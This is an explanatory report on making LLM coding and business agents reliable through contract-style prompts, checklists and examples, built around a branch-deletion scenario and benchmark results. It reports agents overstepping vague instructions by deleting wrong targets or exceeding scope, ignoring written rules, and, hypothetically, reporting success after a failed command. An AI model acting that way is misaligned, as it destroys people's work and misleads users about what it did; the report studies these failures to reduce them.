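# Contract-style prompts, embedded checklists and critique before starting: how far they make LLM agents reliable

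## What agents do with incomplete instructions

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it judges the task done. The tools are programs such as a command shell, a file editor, a search engine or a company's booking system. People use agents to repair code, process refunds and look after servers, and most users control that work mainly through the written instruction that starts it. The agent has to look up, ask about or guess whatever the instruction leaves out, and a wrong guess can lead it to delete something it should have kept.

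Suppose a user types "Delete the old test branches" to a coding agent. A branch is a separate line of changes in a code repository, and this repository has three besides the main line. The branch test/login belongs to the user, who has already merged it, so its changes are safe in the main line. The branch test/payments belongs to a colleague, who has not merged it yet. The third, release-2.4, is the version running in production. The user means only test/login, but the instruction doesn't specify this, and the names are misleading because test/payments also begins with "test".

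### The loop and the harness

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the prompt, runs the model's tool calls and controls what the model may do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a tool call or a message to the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. A message ends the turn and returns control to the user.

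For the branch request, the model's first tool call would probably list the branches, returning three names. The model may then ask the user a question, or it may issue a command to delete test/login or every branch beginning with "test". Unless the harness stops for approval, it will run either deletion command.

The user's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that sets its priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The standing instructions at the top make up the system prompt. Before the user's request, Codex also inserts tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must request permission, any standing instructions from the user or from project context files, and the current working directory.

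Every tool result makes this text longer, and it has to fit in the context window. The window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call to the model can take, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. A remark from an hour earlier, such as "leave the payments work alone", may then reach the model only in condensed form.

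Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the branch request, the outcome is the set of branches left at the end.

Prompt writers have several ways to limit what an agent does in the loop. A contract prompt divides the task into separate clauses covering what must hold before, during and after the work, and what to do if the agent cannot comply. An embedded checklist is a list of separately checkable items that the agent must go through at a stated point, such as just before a delete command. Good and bad examples show the model a right and a wrong way to handle a similar request. With a clarifying question, the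 agent asks the user for the missing fact ("Only test/login, or test/payments as well?"). In a critique before starting, the agent looks for faults in the request or its own plan before its first action.

### Reliability over repeated attempts

All these devices are meant to make agents reliable, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success across repeated executions. A model samples its output, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

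Two measures of repeated success have confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed; *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built on customer-service tasks, introduced it. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

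An agent that succeeds 40% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. That is respectable for some work: a programmer who can run the tests on three candidate patches needs only one that passes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so it will probably fail at least once in eight attempts. For deletions, pass^8 is the more relevant measure because an agent can't try several and keep the best.

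Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n attempts at a task, c of which succeed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Testers then average each estimate over tasks. When n is small, one more success can change an estimate a lot. Nine successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^8 of 9/45, or 0.20, while ten give 1.

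The estimates also assume that one attempt does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones. An agent that deletes test/payments on its first attempt cannot delete it on its second, so a fair test has to restore the repository between attempts.

An agent's average success rate is not enough to calculate its pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k runs of a task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives pass^k as the success rate raised to the power k for independent runs of a single task, but warns that real runs often deviate from this. The formula also fails when the success rate is an average over tasks with different success rates. For example, an agent with a 50% average has a pass^8 of 0.004 if it succeeds half the time on every task, but 0.5 if it always succeeds on half the tasks and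 never on the rest. In the second case, its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Current models show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and access requests, with 20 attempts per task and a reset before each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks every time, so many of its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Results for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, were closer to what independent chance would produce. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so it had both successes and failures on more than three quarters of the tasks.

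### A benchmark of vague requests

Some of that variation comes from the model and some from the request. An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to act correctly. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such instructions, classifies the gaps by what is lacking (the goal, the context or a constraint) and by whether the information is ambiguous or absent. For example, "Delete the old test branches" has a fairly clear goal, but its object is ambiguous because "old" might mean merged or untouched for months. It also lacks any constraint, such as whether the agent may delete other people's work.

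*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what agents do with such gaps. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, contains 69 families of DevOps tasks, meaning the routine work of building, releasing and running software. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The families include deleting stale branches, restarting a deployment, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

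Ji and colleagues vary the wording of each task along three axes:

- Intent has four levels. At the clearest, the instruction states the action in full; at the vaguest, the context has gone and the wording hints at a production system.
- Target also has four levels, from a unique, fully qualified name down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several candidates.
- Blast radius, the reach of a possible mistake, has two. The operation lands either on a contained surface or on a shared or production one, where damage spreads and nobody can undo it.

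That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 variants per family and 2,208 prompts in all. The authors wrote the fully explicit version by hand and derived the other 31 by swapping phrases. The strength of the design is that the repository, the tools and the correct action stay fixed, so any systematic change in behaviour between variants comes from the wording. Each run uses an isolated container with confirmation prompts switched off, so the agent's commands run without approval.

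Scoring compares the environment's state before and after the run, with no language model as judge. It checks three things: whether the agent performed the intended action on the intended object, whether it acted on any other object (wrong target), and whether it went beyond the minimal scope the task required (overscope). A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action with no wrong target and no overscope. A run is an overstep if it has a wrong target, overscope or both.

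In the branch example, deleting only test/login is a safe success. Also deleting test/payments is an overstep, even though the agent did what the user wanted. Overscope can also occur on the right object, if the agent uses a more destructive command than the job needs.

### How often agents overstepped

The tests covered three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) in three harnesses (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex). Depending on the combination of model and harness, the agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all scored runs and in 55.8–67.8% of runs in which they acted at all. The abstract gives the higher range for "runs" without that qualification, which makes the agents look worse than they were. The table gives percentages of all scored runs except in the column for acted runs. "Deferred" covers runs that stopped at an analysis, a plan or a dry run.

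| Model (harness) | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep among acted runs | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (OpenCode) | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Claude Code) | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex-5.1-mini (OpenCode) | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex-5.1-mini (Codex) | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
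| DeepSeek-v4 (OpenCode) | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

(Ji and colleagues also print a rate of "under completion", for runs in which none of the three signals fired. Its values cannot fit their own definitions, because they push the total for every row to between 115 and 121%. The table leaves it out.)

The models differ much more in how often they act than in how well they act. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and Haiku in fewer than half, but when they did act, they overstepped at nearly the same rate. Haiku's result is slightly worse than it looks, because it avoided more of the vague cases and so had an easier set. DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rates of both safe success and oversteps. A benchmark that scored only completed tasks would probably have ranked it first.

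Of the three axes, vagueness about the target accounted for most of the loss in safety. Safe successes fell from 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted when the target was fully named to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Over the same range, wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1% of these runs, and overscope from 31.4% to 87.0%. Agents became only slightly more hesitant, acting in 70.9% of all runs with the clearest target and 59.5% with the vaguest. Multiplying these rates gives rough estimates per 100 runs. With the clearest target, about 48 end in a safe success, 23 in an overstep and 29 in no action. With the vaguest, about 5 end in a safe success, 54 in an overstep and 41 in no action.

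The 8.6% needs careful interpretation because when a phrase fits several objects equally well, even an excellent agent can only guess if it insists on acting. The agents' failure was that they went ahead in six runs out of ten. Even with the target fully named, nearly a third of acted runs went beyond the necessary scope, which is in some ways more worrying, although some of those prompts were still vague about intent. A user who writes "delete test/login" has dealt with most of the risk that the agent acts on the wrong target, but rather less of the risk that it does too much.

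Vague intent had a milder effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, the rate of safe success fell from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest. An agent that knows exactly which branch the user means can often work out what to do with it.

Blast radius had almost no effect on the agents, although a person who learns that a branch is live in production usually slows down. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained surfaces and 64.0% of runs on shared or production ones. When they acted, they succeeded safely in 42.4% and 43.0% of runs, respectively. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this manipulation is weaker than the others because it has only two levels, but the difference was near zero in all five combinations.

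Overscope rates depended more on the kind of object being changed than on the warning about it. On seven of the benchmark's nine system types, the agent changes one bounded thing, such as a branch, a file or a build output, and overscope rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. Branch deletion falls in this safer group. On the two runtime types, where changes go through shared machinery like traffic routing or alerting, the rates were 59.8% and 77.2%.

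### Questions, refusals and deferrals

Agents refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs in any combination. When they did not act, they usually asked a question or deferred. Ji and colleagues used a language model to classify how the runs ended, and a human annotator who checked 100 of its labels blind agreed with 85.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the other axes did not produce the same steady rise. For Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs ending in a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest intent to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. A plausible explanation has been offered, which is that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Vague intent gives it less to ask about specifically. A large blast radius makes the task dangerous but leaves no fact missing, so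 it prompts no particular question.

The harness also affected how often the model asked the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that it asks more in Codex because that harness gives it an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this by adding or removing the tool. They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool, though their own table supports this less than one would expect. Despite asking more often in Codex, the model overstepped about as often there (32.6% of runs) as in OpenCode (32.2%). It also deferred less often in Codex and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). At least some of its questions were probably unnecessary.

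The benchmark cannot measure how much a good question helps, because the run ends when the agent asks one and nobody answers. It also credits only one action per task as correct, although a real operator could consult colleagues and records. The results are rates over runs rather than pass^k, so they do not show how often repeated runs of the same prompt would give different results.

### Newer models

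The three models are no longer the strongest available. *RealCLI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of coding agents on incomplete client requirements, already includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The published UnderspecBench results cover none of these five models, and two other studies give only indirect evidence on how newer models behave.

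Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions at a natural point and had another model continue them in the user's place. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios, for 900 runs in total. Average scores for how far the agent exceeded its mandate were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven runs in ten scored 1. But the specific misstep under study occurred in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the scenario and the model. In one scenario the user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", and Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next model. An agent that does this could respond to "Why do we still have these test branches?" by deleting a week of a colleague's work. The sessions also gave the agents a long history to draw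 on, which an isolated vague command does not, so the low averages are not evidence that newer models have stopped guessing at targets.

The business tasks of Li and colleagues are more like the branch request in one respect. The opening message often lacks facts that the agent needs, and a simulated user supplies them only if the agent asks. A wrong change to the records was the main fault in only about 2% of failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.8% for the older o3-pro. That looks like progress, but each failure received only one label, and most were labelled "tool usage", a broad category that includes agents carrying on as if a failed step had worked. The newer models also had a written policy of between 945 and 3,684 words to follow and a user who answered their questions.

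## Writing the prompt as a contract

The idea of stating a task as a contract comes from programming theory. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed writing a claim about a program as a triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true of the program's state before C runs, and C finishes, then Q will be true of the state afterwards.

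In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used the same two conditions to divide responsibility between parts of a program, and called the method design by contract. Whoever writes the code that calls a routine must make sure the precondition holds, and whoever writes the routine must then make sure the postcondition follows. If the precondition was false, nothing the routine does counts as a fault. The method also uses invariants, conditions that must stay true throughout.

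Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, use the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of n. Its precondition is that n is a whole number greater than 1 and not prime. Its postcondition is that the result divides n, is prime, and is the largest such number. For n = 12 the function must return 3. For n = 1 there is no right answer, so the contract excludes it.

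In an earlier experiment, a language model was asked for the postcondition alone. Its postcondition required only that the result divide n and be prime, so a faulty function that returned 2 for 12 would have passed. With no precondition to exclude n = 1, a checking tool tried that input and reported a bug in a correct program. By Richter and Wehrheim's definitions, the contract was neither sound nor complete. Roughly, a contract is sound if it admits only valid inputs and a correct program always satisfies it, and complete if every faulty program violates it on some input.

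Both faults are easy to commit with the branch request. "Afterwards, test/login is gone" is incomplete, because an agent that deletes all three branches satisfies it. "Afterwards, no branch beginning with test remains" is unsound, because an agent that does what the user meant violates it.

### The clauses and the branch contract

In Meyer's scheme the caller guarantees the precondition, but a user often can't. The user may believe that test/login is merged without having looked this week, so the agent has to check, and it needs an instruction for what to do if the check fails. Unlike with a program, nobody can prove anything about how a model will respond to a clause. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a 2026 paper that applies Hoare's scheme to language model calls, uses the term "prompt-only" for a constraint that the program states to the model but never verifies. Every clause in the following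 contract is prompt-only.

1. Goal: remove one finished branch, so that the branch list is shorter.
2. Target: the branch named exactly test/login in this repository.
3. Preconditions: before deleting anything, check that test/login exists, that the main line contains all its commits, and that I wrote all of them.
4. Permissions: you may list branches, read their history, and delete test/login with the ordinary delete command.
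5. Prohibitions: do not delete, rename, merge or move any other branch at any point. Do not force a deletion.
6. Postconditions and evidence: at the end, test/login is gone and every other branch points to the same commit as at the start. Show me the list of branches with their latest commits, from before and after.
7. Precedence: the prohibitions outrank the goal. If a project file has a different rule about branches, follow the stricter one.
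8. Missing information: if a check fails or you cannot carry it out, delete nothing, tell me which check it was, and wait for my answer.

The first prohibition is also an invariant, since it has to hold throughout the work. Each clause makes a different wrong action a breach:

| Clause | A wrong action it rules out |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deleting old tags and build files as part of a general clean-up |
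| Target | Deleting test/payments because its name begins with "test" |
| Preconditions | Deleting test/login after a colleague has added new work to it |
| Permissions | Deleting the whole local copy and downloading it again without the branch |
| Prohibitions | Merging test/payments so that it counts as finished, or forcing a deletion that the tool refused |
| Postconditions and evidence | Reporting success although the delete command failed |
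| Precedence | Following a line in a context file that tells agents to remove all test branches |
| Missing information | Guessing which branch is the main line in a repository with two candidates |

The target clause matters most, and a user who knows the branch's name can supply it by typing "Delete test/login". The clauses on permissions, prohibitions and evidence are still useful because agents in the UnderspecBench tests often did too much even when the target was fully named. They also help a user who has forgotten the name. For example, "branches beginning with test/ that I created and that the main line already contains" matches only test/login.

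### Role prompts, specifications, legal contracts and budgets

A role prompt, such as "You are a careful release engineer", assigns the model a character. It may change the tone of the work, but it doesn't specify which branch to work on. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) treats persona and output format as separate factors in its experiment. A product specification describes what the finished software should do for its users, so even a perfect one for a login page wouldn't cover which branches an agent may delete while building it.

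Legal contracts work partly through sanctions, which have little effect on an LLM agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that users typically create an agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves no agent to penalise. The paper's "Agent Contract" is mainly a resource budget, with limits on tokens, tool calls, time and money that the surrounding system enforces. Ye and Tan motivate it with a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A budget would have stopped those agents, but it would do little to protect the branches, since deleting all three uses almost none of the budget.

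The terms "prompt contract" and "contract-first prompting" have no clear inventor. The practice goes back at least to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which added preconditions such as n > 0 to programming problems and proposed that they could also clarify the prompt. By 2026 "prompt contract" had several meanings. In *Chiral Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2026), a study of flaws in blockchain programs, it is mostly a list of fields that the model's answer must contain, with the stated advantage that each kind of failure can be traced to a stage. *Praxist* (2026) applies the term to templates for agents with different research roles, while *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) moves the contracts out of the prompt and into the harness. "Contract-first" adds only the requirement that the contract exist before the work begins.

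### Four premises

The case for contract prompts depends on four premises:

1. Many failures come from missing or ambiguous terms.
2. Clauses supply those terms.
3. The model heeds the clauses.
4. The clauses keep their hold through a long task.

Each could be false independently of the others. A contract may contain exactly the right terms and still fail because the model ignores one.

### Do missing terms cause the failures?

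UnderspecBench is good evidence that underspecified prompts cause some failures, because it changed only the wording and safe successes fell sharply. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in teams of agents that write software. Under-specification accounted for 137 of the 256 failures that a team running on GPT-4.1-nano made on short programming problems. When the researchers gave each agent a contract listing the inputs it required and the outputs it had to produce, failures from under-specification fell to 39.

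That looks like a large effect, but the contracts came with structured messages and verification between stages, and nobody has yet tested the parts separately. A language model also sorted the failures into categories. When the same team had to build whole programs from a one-sentence request, where missing terms would probably matter most, under-specification failures fell only from 48 to 46.

The main objection to contract-style prompts is that many failures have causes a contract can do little about, such as an agent misreading an error message. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on classes taken from real open-source projects and found that fuller written descriptions raised accuracy by only 1–3%, a gain that was seldom statistically significant. The "tool usage" failures in the business tasks of Li and colleagues also support this objection, since those agents had a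 written policy.

### Who supplies the terms?

A user who writes a contract can add facts that the original request left out, while a model working from the same request can only rearrange its contents or add guesses. Model-written contracts are therefore a useful test of whether the contract format itself helps, because the user supplies no new information.

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,007 competitive-programming tasks in *Better Specifications, Better Code*. In one condition, five models wrote code directly from the task. In another, each model first wrote a contract with an interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants, then wrote code from both the task and the contract. In the other two conditions, a version of the model fine-tuned to write contracts supplied the contract, which was left unchecked in one condition and went through a round of checking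 and repair in the other. The original model always wrote the code, with one attempt per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No contract | Own contract | Fine-tuned contract | Checked and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 14.60 | 15.59 | 16.68 | 17.87 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 17.97 | 18.67 | 20.46 | 21.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 15.59 | 15.89 | 16.58 | 17.68 |
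| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15.79 | 16.19 | 16.98 | 17.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.66 | 19.76 | 20.56 | 21.15 |

With contract form alone, all five models solved more tasks, by between one and ten out of 1,007. That consistency is mildly encouraging, but Qwen3.5-27B gained only one task. Gidey and colleagues also gave that model only one part of the repaired contracts at a time. It solved 20.66% of the tasks with preconditions alone, 20.95% with postconditions alone and 20.26% with invariants alone. The differences are too small to rank the parts.

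Contracts supplied from outside seem to work better. Newcomb, in *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints for LLM Code*, gave six models class-level specifications with explicit preconditions and postconditions. First-attempt accuracy rose significantly, most in Python and for smaller or weaker models. The benefit probably comes mainly from the extra information, and much less from its arrangement in clauses.

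The objection to the second premise is that clauses may supply the wrong terms. In Gidey and colleagues' experiment, two of the authors judged between 176 and 426 of each model's 1,007 contracts correct, even after repair. The others had clauses that were wrong, vague or missing, or formal expressions that did not match their descriptions. Programs written from correct contracts passed 25–36% of the time, and those written from defective ones 0–19%. Some of that gap must come from easy tasks, which make both the contract and the program easier to get right. Automatic checking was a weak safeguard. For Qwen3.5-27B, the checker missed 185 of 481 defective contracts and flagged 211 of 526 good ones.

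*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) asked 24 models to turn descriptions of programs into formal contracts and found the same weakness. Some contracts looked right but were wrong, often because something in the description was implicit or ambiguous. An agent that drafts its own contract for "Delete the old test branches" might write "Target: all branches beginning with test/", which leaves out "old", and then follow it exactly. The draft is useful only once the user has read it.

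### Do agents heed the clauses?

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for coding agents that receive instructions from several places, including the system prompt, the user, the project's context files and tool descriptions. Its 217 tasks run in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Each task has a checklist of about 33 yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent followed a particular project rule. GPT-5.1 drafted the checklists and people reviewed them. Three models, including GPT-5.1, then scored the full record of each run.

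Eight models from late 2025 passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of the individual checks, but they passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored best on both measures, yet it still broke at least one instruction in more than seven tasks out of ten. If its failures were independent, it would have passed every check in only about 0.6% of tasks, so here too the failures cluster in particular tasks.

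The average across clauses is the wrong measure of whether an agent keeps a contract. An agent that follows seven of the eight clauses in the branch contract scores 87.5%, but the clause it breaks may be the one that protects a colleague's work.

Ding and colleagues also built 32 tasks with a deliberate contradiction between two instruction sources. Models followed the user's request over the project's context file in 67–96% of cases, depending on the model, and the system prompt over the context file in 61–94%. When the user and the system prompt conflicted, models differed on which they followed more often, choosing the user in 40–64% of cases. With so few tasks the percentages are rough, but they suggest that models will often follow a careless request over a contract kept only in a context file. Models also don't appear to share a default order of precedence, which is a reason to write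 a precedence clause.

Agents did better after being told which checks they had failed. When Ding and colleagues added the checks each failed run had missed to the request, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check rose from 38.40% to 45.60%, and ChatGLM-4.6's share rose from 21.37% to 38.17%. An evidence clause is similarly useful because it gives the user something specific to send back.

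The τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks also tests whether agents follow written rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes how each domain has a policy in ordinary language that specifies which changes an agent may make and under which preconditions, and how the correct response in many tasks is to refuse. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, into those the agent must refuse and those it must carry out correctly. Success requires both the right final database and the right content in the conversation. Scores are hard to compare over time because a later release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026).

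A single success rate also combines two abilities, completing tasks and complying with policy. When an agent should refuse a request, getting stuck leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore measures the two abilities separately. But every agent in these tests receives a policy, as in the business tasks of Li and colleagues, so the results show how well agents work under written rules, but not whether rules in contract form work better than the same rules in ordinary paragraphs.

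### Layout, number and placement

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to answering that question. In the first experiment, Eliav asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Every prompt included the same five rules: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the same rules in four layouts (markdown with headings and bullets, plain text, prose, and a table) and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each combination produced 20 essays, and a program checked every rule.

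No layout was consistently best. Markdown and plain text usually differed by only a percentage point or two in the share of rules obeyed, and the better of the two changed as the number of rules grew. Qwen 35B, an open model, did better with plain text at nearly every rule count, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Only Gemini Flash showed large effects. With 40 rules, its share of rules obeyed was 18.1 points lower when they were written as prose than as plain text. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like its own check of the rules.

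Placement mattered about as much as layout, and the direction of its effect also varied. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. The move made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

The number of rules mattered far more. With 10 rules, the models produced a perfect essay in 59–94% of attempts. The rate fell to 35–83% with 20 rules, 9–31% with 40, and at most 2% with 80. The branch contract contains perhaps 15 separate obligations, but these figures can't be applied to it directly. Eliav's rules are arbitrary demands on wording that compete for space in one short text, whereas the clauses about the branch mostly support each other. The experiment also didn't test preconditions or tool use. It is still evidence against the belief that headings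 and numbered clauses alone make a model follow instructions.

A contract can even reduce accuracy. Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, gave a small model of 3 billion parameters a card listing structural decisions for the quantum-computer program it had to write. They call the card a contract, although it has no preconditions or postconditions. On 100 tasks of one type, the card raised the share of programs that matched the reference structure by 32 percentage points when the model had been trained to read such cards, but lowered it by 13 points in a version without that training. Large general-purpose models have been trained on many lists of instructions, so the loss may well not carry over to them. Guo and Huang's advice to run a pilot first is still sensible.

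### Do the clauses last?

Most of the models in Ding and colleagues' tests became less likely to follow every instruction as runs got longer, with the exception of Claude Opus 4.5, which held steady. It is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to forgetting, because difficult tasks take more turns and every turn is another chance to break a rule.

Eliav's second experiment tests whether a model can still find a fact in a very long prompt. All five models recalled facts from an invented encyclopedia almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy depended on the model and the layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82–87% from the other layouts, but at 512,000 tokens plain text was the best layout for Claude Sonnet 5. Recalling a fact on request is easier than remembering, unprompted, that a rule applies to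 the next command, so models probably apply a contract's clauses less reliably than they recalled these facts.

The harness may also condense the history during a long session and drop part of the contract. Users can reduce this risk by keeping the contract short and repeating the prohibitions shortly before the risky step.

### Specifying too early

Specifying everything at the start may also be premature. The user often learns what the task involves only by doing it, and may not know that test/payments exists when typing the request. A detailed contract written at that point turns guesses into rules. Writing it is also laborious, since removing one branch takes eight clauses. Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues say this effort is why developers hardly use design by contract in practice.

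A contract can set strict limits while leaving the details open. For example, a user who doesn't know the repository can still write, "List the branches beginning with test/, with their authors and whether they are merged. Delete nothing until I have named the target." The user then names the target after seeing the list. The agent may propose other changes to the contract as it learns more, but only the user should be able to relax a prohibition, since otherwise the agent could remove any clause that got in its way.

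How much to write then depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Anyone can restore a merged branch from the main line's history, so a short instruction is enough for test/login once the agent has confirmed that it is merged. An unmerged branch may exist nowhere else, so it needs a more detailed instruction. Having the agent look first works well for branches because listing them is quick and changes nothing. It works less well when looking is itself risky, or when nobody will be there to answer the agent until morning.

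## Good and bad examples

A contract clause still depends on how the agent interprets it. If a clause permits the agent to delete "old branches", the agent has to decide which branches are old. The user may find "old" hard to define in advance but easy to judge in particular cases. For instance, a branch merged in March is old, but one with a week of unmerged work isn't. The user can put such judgements into the prompt as examples.

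A user who can write a precise definition may not need examples. Examples are more useful when the definition would need another vague word, such as "finished" or "abandoned", or when the user recognises the right cases but can't say what they have in common.

Models can pick up a task from a few demonstrations in the prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) write such a prompt as a sequence ⟨x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x⟩, with k inputs and their correct outputs followed by the new input x. After several pairs with the same pattern, the most likely continuation is an output for x that fits the pattern. The model's weights don't change, so the examples must stay in the prompt to have an effect. For an agent, a demonstration can be a full record of an earlier run, including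 the model's reasoning, its commands and their results.

Good and bad examples, which the prompt marks as right or wrong, are easy to confuse with two other devices:

- A contrasting pair shows two cases that differ in one feature and call for different actions.
- A bare prohibition ("do not delete unmerged branches") names an action to avoid, with no situation and no alternative.

### Writing a pair for the branches

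Suppose the user means "old" to cover only branches that they wrote themselves and have already merged. Three versions of an invented branch are enough to show this:

| Branch | Author | Commits in the main line | Last change | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test/search | me | all | five weeks ago | delete |
| test/search | me | all but two | five weeks ago | keep |
| test/search | a colleague | all | five weeks ago | keep |

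The two branches I wrote differ only in whether the main line contains all their commits, so only that can explain the different actions. The two fully merged branches differ only in their author. The real test/payments branch is both unmerged and a colleague's. The table has no branch with both features, but either one alone is a reason to keep test/payments.

A badly chosen pair of examples would be "Right: delete test/login. Wrong: delete release-2.4." Both judgements are correct, but the branches differ in name as well as in whether production depends on them. The simplest rule that fits both examples is that any branch whose name begins with "test" can be deleted. An agent that learned this rule would delete test/payments even if production depended on it.

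Pairing test/login with test/payments is better, but the two branches differ in both merge status and author, so the examples don't show which one determines whether a branch should be deleted. An agent that went by author would keep the colleague's work and delete the user's own unmerged branches.

### Early findings

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. It became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could translate and answer questions from such examples alone. In 2022 Min and colleagues found that, on many classification tasks, models lost little accuracy when the examples had random labels instead of correct ones. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding this way: the format of the examples seemed to matter more than their content.

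That finding is a reason for caution with bad examples, because "wrong" is also a label, and a model that is little affected by it may imitate the bad example. However, in 2023 Chia and colleagues introduced contrastive chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning for the same question. They reported better accuracy than with correct reasoning alone, so their models evidently made some use of the difference.

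Failures can also be useful without appearing in the prompt. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses a model's failures to select correct examples that resemble them. This method beat the other ways of choosing examples on seven reasoning datasets, although using four or six failures lowered accuracy on one of the datasets. All this work tested models, not agents, on questions with a single answer.

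### Reasoning models and agents

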